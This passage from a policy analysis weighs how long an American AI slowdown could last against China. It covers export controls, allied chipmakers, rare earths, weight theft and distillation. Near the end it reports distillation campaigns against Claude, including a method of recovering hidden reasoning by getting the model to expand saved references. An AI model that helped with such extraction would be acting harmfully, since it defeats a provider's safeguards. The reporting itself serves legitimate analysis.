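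There are early signs of such a slowdown. Z.ai missed its November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The new compute restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. If Moonshot's releases really came half as often and each brought the same improvement as before, its pace would fall by half, close to the 53 percent in the calculation. But these are anonymous accounts from two companies, and Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

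### How long a slowdown the lead allows

tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that today's gap does not settle the matter, because China might slow down when America does. The table below shows how long American labs could stop before China caught up, with China either keeping up full American speed or falling to 53 percent of it.

| American lead | China keeps full speed | China falls to 53 percent |
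|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 7.5 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 23 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 45 months |

With today's lead, a halt of about six months is realistic, and a year is possible only if much of China's progress depends on America. Even if China slowed to 53 percent of its current pace, a two-year halt would require a lead of about 13 months and a three-year halt about 19. Anthropic's range includes both figures, but no current measurement of the best models on each side supports either. Unreleased American models might add some months to the lead, though probably not enough for a two-year halt.

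American labs would have to keep racing until about 2028 to build the larger lead, and Kokotajlo sees an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of that year. The lead might therefore not be large enough until after the most dangerous period has begun, when it could also run out much sooner than the table suggests.

The evidence supports only a milder version of a two- or three-year slowdown starting now, in which American labs slow to China's pace and keep their lead. This would require America's chip advantage to last throughout.

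## Do export controls keep China slower?

America's chip advantage over China comes partly from export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese labs say the controls have left them short of compute, though they still buy, rent and smuggle a good deal of it. Strict controls could add several months to a slowdown that starts from today's lead, but they probably would not hold for two or three years.

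### Thresholds, licences and lists

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It sets the threshold mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. BIS also considers memory speed. For chips above the threshold, it has usually applied a "presumption of denial" to China, meaning that it refuses a licence unless the applicant makes a strong case for one. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies that need a licence even for goods that others can buy without one.

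Export controls restrict sales, so a Chinese company can try to use chips without appearing to buy them, either by renting computing time in another country or by working through a firm that looks foreign on paper. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes how the Singapore company Megaspeed got its chips. In late 2023, three weeks after BIS blocked sales to companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere in the world, a newly formed Singapore firm took over Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, though it had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba became its main customer, and Megaspeed bought AI chips with billions of dollars from financiers. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was officially Singaporean.

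Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. McGuire notes that American companies can still sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence.

### Four years of changing rules

The US government first restricted chip-making tools in 2019, according to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). It added AI chips in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules to close loopholes, according to the trade law firm ST&R's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). In December 2024, BIS extended the rules to more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

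In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a Hopper-generation Nvidia chip. IFP calculated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China in limited numbers.

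BIS put the new policy into force on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter has to certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and its shipments to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. More powerful chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial.

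Few chips shipped at first. By May 2026 BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but U.S. records marked them as not shipped (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). The Chinese government was also cautious. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s had reached ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive gave no reason (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

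Until November, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The release of Kimi K3 in July drew attention to these rentals, and by August BIS was mapping them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts the rentals by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach that total. The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

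The new rule also has gaps. Unconnected data centres do not count toward a shared total, so a Chinese lab could rent a little from many of them. That would suit small experiments better than a large training run, which needs thousands of chips working together. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", which is a weak threat to an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

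### How many chips get through

The number of smuggled chips is unknown. Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for figures on December 3, 2026, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. But *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In a written statement to the committee, Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

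One court case cited by Anthropic gives some idea of the scale of smuggling. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, slightly more than Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales there in the August-to-October quarter. At an assumed round figure of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server's cost, the servers would have held about 62,000 chips.

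For comparison, IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that 280,000 H200s would have given the Chinese lab DeepSeek as much computing power as Colossus 2, one of the largest American AI data centres, as of March. One smuggling ring would matter to a single lab but would not close the national gap. Legal sales could narrow that gap far more. IAPS calculates that exports at the January rule's maximum would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent above its projected 2026 level. If Chinese labs shared the new chips in proportion to their existing compute, that would cancel the 3.5-fold advantage that Parrack attributes to a leading American lab.

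Rented chips may matter more than smuggled ones. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. The November rule could therefore slow China more than a crackdown on smugglers would, if BIS enforces the rule.

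### China's own chips

Chinese factories cannot yet replace what the controls keep out. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, and according to IFP, Huawei does not plan a chip that matches it until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Even if Huawei meets that schedule, IFP expects manufacturing bottlenecks to limit Chinese output to between 1 and 4 percent of American production. China also struggles to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum expects China to overcome its dependence on foreign memory in 2027 or 2028, earlier than most supporters of controls assume.

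Chinese developers mostly agree that compute holds them back. Anthropic reports that executives at leading labs call a lack of compute a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose which executives to cite, but Moonshot's forecast also suggests that compute is a constraint. Moonshot expects its release cycle to double in length without overseas compute.

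China has also tried to get more from the chips it has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that is supposed to pool computing power across the country much like an electrical grid. If the network worked well enough for training, it could supply computing power to the single pooled Chinese project that Parrack raises as a possibility.

### What controls add to a slowdown

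Supporters of a slowdown have reason to want export controls because controls lengthen the delay that a lead allows. A lead of L months allows a delay of L/h months, where h is the homegrown share of China's speed, and controls lower h by leaving Chinese labs with fewer chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2, 2026) goes further, arguing that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, America can adopt them only if China slows down too. Lifland would also try to slow China if America had to keep developing AI without a deal.

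Rhodium Group estimates how much America's compute advantage would change under two policies. In the looser one, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the government enforces its limits on smuggling and rentals and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on whether China expands its own chip production.

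The last column of the table is a rough calculation that does not come from Rhodium Group. It combines the square-root rule with Parrack's estimate that American labs are 1.9 times as fast when the national advantage is nine to one. A six-month lead allows a delay of 6 × 1.9 × √(G/9) months when the national advantage is G to one.

| Policy and year | Chinese chip production | American compute advantage | Delay from a six-month lead |
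|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, 2027 | – | 7 to 1 | 10 months |
| Stricter, 2027 | – | 12 to 1 | 13 months |
| Looser, 2030 | Expands slowly | 5 to 1 | 8.5 months |
| Looser, 2030 | Expands quickly | 3 to 1 | 6.5 months |
| Stricter, 2030 | Expands slowly | 17 to 1 | 15.5 months |
| Stricter, 2030 | Expands quickly | 5 to 1 | 8.5 months |

Strict export controls would add about three months to a slowdown in 2027 and between two and seven months in 2030. The gain would grow with the lead, so a country a year ahead would gain twice as much as one six months ahead. Controls could also lengthen the lead if America tightened them well before slowing down. But they would not make a six-month lead long enough for a two-year slowdown.

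### The case that controls backfire

Huang and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls push China toward self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. AI Central, a newsletter, blames Washington's policy reversals more than the controls themselves. It argues that Chinese planners learned that Washington could revoke, restore and revoke again their access to American chips faster than any supply chain could adjust. By the time Washington eased its H200 policy, Beijing had already started a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund.

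Anthropic replies that China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the controls, with programmes such as Made in China 2025. Beijing's conduct in 2026 supports that reply, because it suggests that the government does not want to depend on Nvidia. When offered the H200, Beijing let the chips in slowly and in small numbers instead of allowing its companies to buy all they could, while domestic chips took the largest share of the Chinese market.

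Even if critics are right that strict controls would make China's chip industry expand quickly while looser ones would keep its growth slow, America's advantage in 2030 would be five to one either way, by Rhodium Group's figures. In 2027 it would still be larger under strict controls. The critics would need to show that the harm comes after 2030 or takes a different form.

One such harm is lost sales. At the rate of its last licensed quarter, Nvidia would give up almost $10 billion a year by staying out of China. Another is hostility. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a zero-sum view that whoever first builds human-level AI wins, which gives each country reason to treat the other's progress as a threat. China could also retaliate. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates America and its partners as dominant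 in semiconductors but China as dominant in critical raw materials. It also rates the two sides as level in AI models, which suggests that dominance in chips has so far done little to hold back Chinese models.

### Controls and the chance of a deal

Marsh doubts that anyone can say whether export controls help on balance. A larger lead lets America spend more on safety without falling behind. It also affects the chances of a deal, because China has a strong reason to seek one when it expects to lose the race, while America has less reason to accept one when it feels comfortable. If America wants a deal and China is stalling, controls could push China to negotiate. If both are fairly keen, controls could prevent a deal by easing the pressure on America to agree.

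Chip controls also make a later deal harder to verify, because inspectors would struggle to find smuggled chips. Marsh is somewhat more favourable to controls on chip-making tools, which slow China's efforts to build its own chip industry rather than encourage them, though he thinks they could still backfire in the long run. He would pair them with looser rules for chips whose location or use can be verified.

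Marsh's doubts matter less for a government-led slowdown than for a deal. He thinks chip controls are probably useful if America is acting without China and advanced AI is close. But a government would have to decide on them early, because chips already in China keep working after a ban. Controls that begin on the day of a slowdown would take a year or more to have much effect. A government that held off to keep talks friendly would start its slowdown against a better-equipped rival if the talks failed. Rented compute is an exception, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer at once.

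### Would they last as long as the slowdown?

Washington has a poor record of keeping its export controls steady. In less than two years it announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, allowed H200 sales to China, and then restricted chip rentals. Export control law lets BIS change these rules without advance notice or public comment. A president could therefore tighten them within days of ordering a slowdown, or loosen them just as quickly in exchange for a trade deal.

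The government's actions have also conflicted. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the preceding months, the head of BIS had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Rhodium Group also cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the strict and loose ones, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

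Congress could make the controls harder to undo. McGuire expects that by the end of 2026 it will pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. He also expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chip-making tools. An 18-month ban that began in January 2027 could expire in mid-2028. That would cover a one-year slowdown that started promptly, but a three-year slowdown would extend into the next president's term, and Congress would have to renew the ban to cover it.

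China's own chip production sets a similar limit. Through 2027 its chips will probably be too few and too weak to make up for lost imports. By Rhodium Group's figures, a successful expansion would cut America's advantage under strict controls from 17-to-1 to 5-to-1 by 2030, and shorten the delay a six-month lead allows from over 15 months to less than nine. A government planning a long slowdown would therefore need to track Chinese chip production and overseas rentals throughout, and be ready to speed its labs up again if either grew faster than expected.

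## What would the plan need from the countries that make chips and chip tools?

Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea largely determine how quickly China can expand its chip production. For a slowdown of about a year, America mainly needs Taiwan and South Korea to keep advanced chips and memory from Chinese labs. For a slowdown of two or three years, it also needs the Netherlands and Japan to withhold chip-making machines from China. Their companies would lose sales to protect America's lead while America deliberately gave up part of that lead by slowing its own labs.

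### Who supplies what

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Each one has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

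Chinese factories use an older type of lithography machine, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). ASML has 98.7 percent of the market for these machines, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). They can make fairly advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times, which adds cost and errors.

Low and colleagues used ASML's history to estimate how long China would need to replace these machines. They expect commercial-scale Chinese production of immersion DUV machines in the mid-2030s and of EUV machines in the late 2030s. A month after they published, news broke that a state-backed Shanghai company had begun mass-producing immersion machines, and ASML's shares fell more than 7 percent in a day. But James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, about 4 percent of ASML's 130, so the forecast for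 commercial scale could still be right.

China is further behind in EUV. Its prototype machine had made no chips by August. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source, while commercial machines use hundreds of watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that this light source, which is only one part of a machine, is three to five years from mass production.

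TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses ASML's machines to manufacture almost all of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. American controls bar it from selling such chips to China, though Huawei still obtained some TSMC wafers. In 2025 the AI Futures Project predicted that China could make significant numbers of its own AI chips in the early 2030s if America enforced its controls poorly. Firm enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay this until the late 2030s. By that estimate, better enforcement and allies' help in controlling tools could together delay China by five years or more, but nearly all of the benefit would come after 2030.

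Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used in printing circuits, and Japanese companies make most of the photoresist. China may find some other tools easier to replace than lithography machines. James reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in etching and deposition, but this is weak evidence of their strength because KLA specialises in inspection.

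South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Huawei's large AI server system of 2025 used Samsung memory and TSMC wafers, but AI Futures Project notes that it still needed about twice the wafer area and twice the memory area of Nvidia's system to match its performance. With Chinese wafers and memory, it would probably be even less efficient.

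| Product | Main suppliers | When China might replace it | Current rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, the only seller | Late 2030s | Dutch licence; none ever shipped |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, 98.7 percent | Mid-2030s at commercial scale | Dutch licence |
| Advanced AI chips | TSMC, roughly nine tenths | Early to late 2030s | American restrictions since 2022 |
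| Coating machines and photoresist | Japanese companies, roughly nine tenths | Unclear | Japanese licence for advanced equipment since 2023 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, roughly four fifths | 2027 or 2028, by Futurum's forecast | American licence since December 2024, including for Korean-made memory |

### How American law reaches foreign factories

Export law normally covers goods that leave the country. The foreign direct product rule extends American licensing to goods that foreign companies make with American software or technology, or in plants whose major equipment is based on American technology. TSMC may therefore need an American licence to sell a Chinese customer a chip made in Taiwan, even though the chip never enters the United States. In 2020 the American government used the rule against Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

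A related rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. It usually applies only when those parts make up more than a set share of the product's value, but for some chip tools any American part is enough. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* explains that Washington had far-reaching control over ASML's machines because ASML uses American suppliers.

The United States can also leave licensing to an ally that has a suitable rule of its own. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for two older immersion lithography machines, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML (2024) announced that it would therefore apply for those licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. This lets an ally keep formal control of its exports while following much the same policy as the United States.

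Washington also has military leverage, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies and Taiwan relies on American weapons. Congress deals with defence and trade together. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) lists Taiwan, AI and supply chains as the leading themes of this year's proposals, and lawmakers have tried to add new demands on allied toolmakers to the bill.

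### From alignment in 2023 to the MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to bring their export controls closer to America's. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment that July. The Dutch rules took effect on September 1 and covered ASML's newer immersion machines, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*. The Dutch government added the two older models in 2024. In April 2025 it added some measuring and inspection equipment, as it announced in *Klever* (2025).

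China remained a large customer under these rules. It bought 41 percent of the machines ASML sold in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The Dutch also diverged from American policy on maintenance and repairs. Lithography machines need constant servicing, so a ban on servicing could reduce China's output from the machines it already owns. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says such a ban could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years.

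American lawmakers tried to close both gaps in April 2026 with the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and a companion House bill. The Senate bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt countrywide controls on key tools and to stop sales and servicing for listed Chinese factories. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, for an ally making verifiable progress. If diplomacy failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the ally's products, including any foreign product with any American content. It could lift those controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules.

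The Dutch government objects mainly to the MATCH Act applying outside the United States. A foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML's finance chief argued that the limits would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. In late November Prime Minister Rob Jetten promised to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

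Negotiators have since softened the servicing ban. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that under the revised text ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. On December 3, the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. But five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and expected it might slip to next year.

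### What allies would lose, and what they might ask for

The Dutch are resisting export controls meant to keep America ahead. A slowdown would make the request for those controls harder to justify, because America would be using up the lead that its allies were forgoing revenue to protect. Dutch officials could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers while American labs deliberately let Chinese labs catch up.

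America could reply that a longer delay makes AI safer for everyone. If the danger is an AI takeover, the Dutch would benefit from avoiding it as much as Americans would. But each ally would bear all of its own lost sales while sharing the benefit with the whole world, so each would prefer to free-ride and let the others enforce the controls. An ally that doubts the danger has even less reason to give up sales.

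The direct costs are large for ASML but small compared with American spending on AI. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy say in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres this year. If the $9 billion is an annual figure, compensating ASML in full would cost about 1.3 percent of that. Money is probably not the main obstacle, then, though Japanese and Korean companies might want compensation too.

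Allies might also ask for access to American models. America would give up fairly little by agreeing, because pacing can free compute for customers. Access to unreleased models would be more valuable, but it would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

Washington would find it harder to give allies a say in the slowdown. An ally might want to help decide when the slowdown begins, what counts as adequate safety work, and when American labs may speed up again. Washington would probably resist a foreign veto over that last decision, since it might have to act quickly if China came close to automating AI research. It could more easily accept giving allies a right to inspect the safety work and be consulted. That would also address a fear other countries have in *AI 2040*'s sabotage story, that America is using the delay to build an AI only it controls.

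The MATCH Act offers chipmaking countries few incentives to cooperate. It calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best and most sustainable path, but only requires officials to describe and assess such incentives. Its countrywide controls do exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China, a concession that matters to South Korea because Samsung and SK Hynix both have factories there.

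### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a broader bargain, in which democracies build AI infrastructure together through a network without a formal structure. Members would speed up approval of each other's data centres, invest jointly in minerals and other weak points, and research AI safety together. They would also share standards for transparency and incident reporting. Allies would gain revenue and a say in how AI develops, while the United States would gain land, electricity and capital.

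The proposal was not written for a slowdown, but it suits one better than its emphasis on construction suggests. According to the proposal, democracies need to gain ground relative to other countries, but the world does not need a faster build-out overall, and a clear lead would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. America needs its compute advantage to last while its labs slow down, and data centres in allied countries could help preserve it.

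Putting American data centers in allied countries would give those allies more power over the plan. The European Union hosted less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country or bloc with even a single-digit share could do real harm by credibly threatening to take that compute offline. A president who moved much of America's frontier compute abroad might later have to negotiate the slowdown with every host country.

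The Trump administration has begun a smaller effort, Pax Silica, to secure key parts of the AI supply chain with partner countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call it a good first step but see few signs of how it will work, and worry that it may focus on the Gulf states for data centres. Allies have other options if America offers too little. France is pursuing a data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion with the United Arab Emirates, and Canada's prime minister has called for coalitions of middle powers.

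### What one defection would cost

How much an ally's defection would shorten the delay depends on what the ally sells and how soon China could use it. As a rough guide, the square-root rule implies that doubling China's compute shortens the delay by about 29 percent, which would cut the 13-month delay estimated earlier for strict controls in 2027 to about nine months.

Finished chips could help China fastest, so Taiwan's cooperation matters most in a short slowdown. Korean memory would also help quickly, because Chinese factories already make processors but don't have enough memory for them. Chip-making machines would take longer to help, since a factory has to install them, raise its output and deliver chips to data centres. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating in the first month of a one-year slowdown, little would therefore change before the slowdown ended.

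Dutch cooperation could matter a great deal by 2030. Going by Rhodium Group's figures for strict controls, a fast expansion of Chinese chip production would take seven months off the delay that a six-month lead allows. If machines from the Dutch company ASML alone determined whether China could expand that fast, losing Dutch cooperation would shorten the delay by the full seven months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because China might expand quickly with its own tools or struggle even with ASML's.

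If a government refused to cooperate, its companies would still not be free to sell. Washington could use the foreign direct product rule against ASML, which could hardly replace its American suppliers within a few years. The larger danger is a gap between announcing controls and enforcing them, which could last 240 days under the Senate bill. If a third of ASML's immersion machines went to China in that time, close to China's share of all ASML machines in 2025, Chinese factories would gain about 28. At five a year, Chinese toolmakers would need more than five years to build as many. Dutch licensing would probably keep the number lower, but a government planning a long slowdown has good reason to settle tool controls before it announces anything.

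### If Taiwan stopped making chips

Taiwan is unlikely to defect, because it depends so much on American protection. The greater risk is that a blockade, war or earthquake stops its factories. America would then lose most of its supply of new AI chips, while China would lose less because the controls already cut it off from many of them.

The compute advantage would shrink gradually, because American companies would keep the chips they have. Suppose they hold nine times China's compute and would normally double it in a year, and Chinese factories produce 4 percent as many chips as American companies normally add, the top of IFP's range. If American companies added no chips for a year, their advantage would fall to about 6.6 to 1 instead of growing to about 13 to 1. With a six-month lead, the possible delay would be a little under 10 months instead of almost 14.

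That estimate leaves out factories in South Korea and the United States, which would reduce the loss, and the fighting, which could matter far more. A US president at war over Taiwan would probably want American labs to work at full speed. China would gain little from capturing TSMC's factories intact unless it could also get foreign parts, chemicals and servicing.

Moving production to the United States would reduce the risk, and TSMC has already built factories in Arizona. But many Taiwanese see the factories at home as a reason for other countries to defend the island. If the United States wanted Taiwan both to enforce a slowdown and to give up that protection, Taiwan could reasonably ask for firmer security guarantees in return.

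### China's hold on rare earths

China can also pressure the countries that enforce the controls. It refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced export rules that covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. It suspended the rules for a year after trade talks with Washington.

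On November 9, 2026, the day before that suspension was due to end, China extended it only to January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has kept an older licensing system for seven other rare earths, including two that are critical for high-performance magnets. It has also suspended most of its curbs on selling gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to America, but only until January 27, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times that this showed goodwill, while Global Rift sees the short rare-earth extension as a reminder of who controls the supply. Beijing could restore both sets of restrictions within weeks of an American slowdown by letting the suspensions lapse.

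In 2025 the Dutch government briefly took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. Beijing then halted exports of Nexperia's chips, which threatened to stop production at car factories, and resumed them after talks between Trump and Xi, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). A similar dispute during a slowdown could turn European carmakers against controls that otherwise cost them nothing. New refineries for rare earths would take years to build, so stockpiles would be more useful for a slowdown that begins soon. America could also promise to share its own stocks with any ally that China singles out.

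## Can the lead survive theft and copying?

China can narrow America's lead by stealing a model's weights, learning the methods behind it, or distilling it, which means training its own models on the American model's outputs. Chinese labs already distil on a large scale. Stolen weights would do the most damage because they could erase the lead in a day, and American labs probably cannot yet stop a determined state from taking them. A slowdown would give the labs time to improve their security, but a short one would end before they finished.

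### What a rival gains from each route

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) reported that GPT-4 cost about $78 million to train, while running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A country that stole the leader's best weights would catch up whether it had been four months or two years behind, but it would still need chips to run the model and its own research to get any further.

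Stolen methods are worth less at first but stay useful longer. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a lab can use a stolen method in every later model. They report that each year better methods have roughly tripled what labs get from the same compute, while training compute has grown about fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, methods therefore account for about 40 percent of the combined growth. By that rough measure, a Chinese lab that learned every American method from the past six months would catch up by about two and a half months.

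Much of this copying requires no crime. Researchers talk, change jobs and work out methods from public hints. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Distillation requires only access to the model. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, and a threefold saving would be worth almost five months by the same measure. The present gap of four to eight months already reflects this copying, so stopping distillation might widen it. A theft would shrink the gap further.

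Distilled copies are also imperfect. On a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 percent. The largest of several smaller models trained on R1's outputs scored 62 percent, and the smallest 34 percent. Epoch AI adds that strong reasoning usually also requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, which distillation does not replace.

| Route | Share of a six-month lead | How soon | Main limit |
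|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | All of it | At once | Chips to run the model |
| Stolen or published methods | About two and a half months | After a new training run, perhaps three months | Compute and skilled engineers |
| Distillation | Up to about five months, mostly reflected in today's gap | Days to collect the data, then training | Works only on models the rival can query |

### The distillation campaigns

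In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven Chinese labs and gives much larger numbers.

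| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average. Epoch AI says that about four billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and at that rate it could have collected four billion tokens in under two days if each exchange held 1,000 tokens.

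The labs mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes out before answering. Anthropic hides the raw reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which could speed up its research even if it never trained on Claude's answers.

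On September 8, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. It said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. The agencies said distillation made development "significantly shorter" but did not estimate by how much. Some of their dates look wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and R1 had come out early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

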